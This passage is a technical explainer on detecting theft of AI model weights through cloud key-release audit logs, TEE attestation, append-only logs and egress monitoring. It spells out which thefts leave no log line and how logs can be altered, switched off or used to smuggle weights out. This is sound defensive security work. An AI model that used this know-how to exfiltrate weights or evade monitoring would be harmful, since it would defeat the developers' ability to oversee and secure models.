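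If a rogue machine obtains the key, the log has 51 lines but the restart schedule has only 50 entries. Comparing the two reveals the extra release, even if the machine presented a convincing forged attestation. If the outsider from the earlier example breaks into a running guest on day ten and copies the weights, the log still has 50 lines, because the guest already had the key.

Servers also crash, so a real log will rarely match the schedule exactly. If two servers crash in a week, the developer expects 52 lines, and a tired administrator may accept 53. Matching each release to a particular server and start is safer than counting lines. A host administrator could deliberately crash a server to explain a release to a rogue machine, but the crashed server would then need its own release or stay without its model.

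Some extra lines in the audit trail are harmless. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains that Amazon's key service accepts an attestation for up to five minutes and ignores its nonce. A malicious host that has the necessary account credentials and can observe the attestation could therefore submit it several times. Each request could add a line, but the host could not read the replies because the service encrypts them to the guest's public key. These lines would all contain the same enclave identifier, which helps distinguish them from a release to another machine. NVIDIA's reference architecture avoids this problem by requiring a fresh nonce from the verifier.

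AWS warns that its log files are not in chronological order, so a program also has to sort the entries before the comparison.

### What else the record is good for

An attacker with a stolen administrator account can edit the release policy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Even if the attacker then restores the old policy, the log contains both edits and the decryption between them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* lists changes to access policies under Admin Activity and decryptions under Data Access, so an investigator there has to combine two logs.

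Ruiz and Vílchez López describe a common mistake in which a developer adds an attestation requirement to the policy but leaves an older rule that lets administrators decrypt without one. Anyone with administrator access can exploit the older rule without editing the policy. On AWS, a decryption record contains attestation fields only if the request included a signed attestation, so a record without them is a strong warning sign and a good trigger for an alarm.

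Alarms on refused requests are useful because a refusal may mean that someone is trying out an unapproved image, or that a server is still starting an image the developer recently withdrew.

An alarm usually comes too late to save a 32-byte key. Microsoft says Key Vault's log entries can take up to ten minutes to appear. But a thief who still has to download the 1 TB ciphertext at 1 Gbit/s will have only 75 GB, or 7.5%, by then, so the developer can still block the download and re-encrypt the weights.

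The developer can use the audit trail to find flawed or misconfigured guests. If an image has a serious bug, a search for the image's hash lists the servers that received the key while running it. The same method can find enclaves in debug mode, which exposes their memory to the server's operator. Ruiz and Vílchez López note that in this mode the measurements of the image, kernel and application are all zeros. Their scanner searches the last 90 days by default, which in the example covers about 640 releases. It cannot find an enclave that never contacted the key service, or one that started before the search period and is still running.

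If a copy of the model turns up online, the log can help narrow the investigation. If the log is complete and every release matches a planned start, an unapproved machine probably did not get the key from the service, so investigators can concentrate on the approved guests, the hosts and the people with access to unencrypted copies. Without a log, they cannot rule anything out. Microsoft warns that confirming whether someone accessed the material is then difficult, and that the customer may have to treat it as compromised.

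### Thefts that leave no line

The table lists what each event in the example would add to the release log.

| Event | New lines in the release log |
|---|---|
| A server restarts as planned | One |
| A rogue machine presents a forged attestation | One, which looks genuine |
| An attacker edits the policy and decrypts the data key | One, without attestation fields, plus the policy edits |
| An intruder in a running guest copies the weights | None |
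| Someone reads the key or the weights through a side channel | None |
| A thief decrypts stolen ciphertext with a copied key | None |
| A researcher copies an unencrypted checkpoint | None |

The forged attestation is the only one of these thefts whose detection depends on how carefully the developer reads the log. The service logs the request as a normal success with an approved measurement, so the developer can detect the theft only by noticing more key releases than planned. Even that fails if the thief's request replaces a planned one, for example because an accomplice keeps a server switched off and reports it as running.

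The use of a copied key is especially hard to detect from the log because the thief may have obtained the key from a legitimate release. The log records that release correctly but not the later decryption, which happens on a computer that never contacts the service. An uneventful log is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen the weights.

### Who can alter the log or switch it off?

Often the person who can edit the release policy can also interfere with the log. AWS logs events by default and makes recent ones available, but to keep a lasting record the customer has to create a "trail" that copies entries to storage. On Azure, the customer has to switch logging on, and the entries go to the customer's own storage account, where the customer manages access and deletes old logs. Google Cloud customers cannot switch off the Admin Activity log, but for most services they have to switch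 on the Data Access log, which records decryptions.

An administrator of the whole cloud account can therefore steal the key and then delete the stored record of the theft. Keeping the log in a separate account with a different administrator prevents this. AWS also supplies digest files, which contain signed hashes of the log files, but these reveal a changed or missing file only if someone checks them. AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* warns that when customers encrypt their logs with their own key, users without permission to decrypt cannot read them. The developer should give investigators that permission before an incident.

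The cloud provider is harder to check because it writes the log. Trail of Bits says Amazon insiders could theoretically tamper with traffic between an enclave and the key service. It also notes that a developer can forbid further changes to a key's policy, but Amazon's support staff can restore the default policy at the key owner's request. Trail of Bits does not know how Amazon verifies these requests. An attacker who successfully impersonated the owner could undo the restriction.

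### Three kinds of log

A developer who only wants to find mistakes can use the provider's ordinary log, but a developer who has to convince a regulator or a business partner needs a log that the developer cannot change without being detected.

| Log | What it proves to the developer | What it proves to an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud log | Which requests the provider recorded, if no administrator has changed the files | Little, unless the auditor can check the provider's signatures and trusts the provider |
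| Copy held by a separate party | That nobody in the developer's own account changed the entries after sending them | The same, if the auditor trusts the separate party |
| Public append-only log | That nobody has removed or altered a published entry unnoticed | The same, without having to trust the developer |

The operator of a public append-only log publishes a single hash of all its entries, and a new hash whenever the log grows. Independent computers called witnesses sign the new hash only if the new version of the log still contains everything in the old one. The operator then cannot show one history to the developer and another to the auditor unless enough witnesses cooperate. transparency.dev's *Hardening witnesses with confidential computing* describes a witness that runs in a TEE on Google Cloud and publishes proofs for auditors. This protects the witness's signing key from the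 host, but the witness then depends on the same kind of hardware as the guests it helps to monitor.

Developers already use public logs for approved images, but those logs don't record key releases or policy changes. In August 2026, Trail of Bits knew of no public append-only log of Amazon's key service policies that outsiders could independently verify. The firm suggests public monitoring that would alert users when a policy changes.

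Publishing complete release records would reveal how many servers a developer runs and when they restart. The developer can instead publish a hash of each record and show the record itself only to an auditor, who checks that the two match. Publishing the hashes in fixed-size daily batches, padded with dummy entries, would also hide the number of releases.

Even a perfect append-only log proves only that published entries are still there, not that the service published every release. To prove that, the service has to write the entry before it gives out the key, and the auditor has to verify that its software always does so. A service that runs in a TEE with published code can offer this assurance through its own attestation. A customer of a cloud provider's key service cannot add such a step to the provider's software, so the customer has to trust the provider to log every release.

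### Records that fill the gap

Four other records cover some of the time after the release.

**The guest** can report new programs, new network connections and crashes. Crashes can be a sign of attack, because an attacker who has to guess a memory address will often guess wrong and crash the inference server. If the server then has to request the key again to reload the model, the failed attempts also appear in the release log. Google Cloud lets a confidential guest send its start-up messages and return codes to an outside log. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, operators have also been able to monitor a guest's memory use since December 2023, if the developer of the guest's software permits it. The attestation token records whether this monitoring is on, so a release policy can check it.

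An intruder who gains full privileges can falsify anything the guest reports from then on. The guest should therefore send its reports out immediately, so that the intruder cannot erase the earlier ones. An alarm should go off if the guest suddenly stops reporting.

The accelerator receives 125 GB of weights when the model loads and does not normally send them back. An intruder who copies them into the guest's memory causes a large transfer out of the accelerator. The guest's driver could count these bytes, but an intruder could change the driver. The host can count them independently, because encryption hides a transfer's contents but not its size. The signal is less clear on servers that regularly move intermediate results from the accelerator to main memory to save space. The accelerator's performance counters may be unavailable, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend switching them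 off to prevent leaks.

The network record is the most important because anyone stealing the weights remotely has to send data out. In the example, a server that writes 10,000 tokens per second sends about 24 GB of text a week, and a full copy of the weights is about 41 times as large. A gateway outside the guest can log the outgoing volume, and an intruder inside the guest cannot alter that log. A thief who sends the weights out slowly can stay within the normal variation in traffic, so developers combine the record with an egress limit.

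The storage log helps detect misuse of copied keys, because the thief also needs the encrypted weights. If 50 servers each download the weights once a week, a 51st download that week is as suspicious as a 51st key release. A host administrator can avoid this log by copying the encrypted file from a server's own disk.

These records are most useful together. If a server sends out 300 GB in a week, the release log shows which image it started with, the guest's reports may include a crash that preceded a break-in, and the accelerator's traffic indicates whether the data could have been weights.

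### How logging inside the guest can leak secrets

Logs have to leave the guest to be useful, and the TEE no longer protects them once they do. Anyone who can open a log, including administrators the TEE was supposed to exclude, can then read any secrets in it.

The most dangerous log is a memory dump, which many systems write automatically when a program crashes. A dump of the inference server may contain users' prompts, the data key if the guest has not erased it, and whatever part of the weights is in main memory. If a malformed request crashes the server and the dump goes to ordinary storage, anyone with access to that storage can read it without breaking into the server. Detailed error messages pose a similar but smaller risk, as when the LiteLLM gateway logged API keys.

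Measurements that look harmless can also leak information. A log of the exact length and timing of every answer gives a host administrator information that side-channel attackers have to work hard to obtain.

An intruder can also steal the weights by disguising them as log messages. If the guest may write 1 MB of free text per second, sending all 1 TB takes less than 12 days. Log traffic therefore has to count toward the egress limit, even if it goes to the developer's own monitoring system.

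NVIDIA requires its architecture to audit attestation and key release without recording prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data. An operator could apply the same rule inside the guest by allowing only fixed-size messages with a short list of permitted fields, such as an event code, a time and a program's hash. A program outside the guest can reject any message that does not match this format. At 200 bytes a minute, a server sends 288 kB of log data a day. An intruder who filled every byte with stolen weights would need about 9,500 years to send the model, but could still send the 32-byte data key in a single message.
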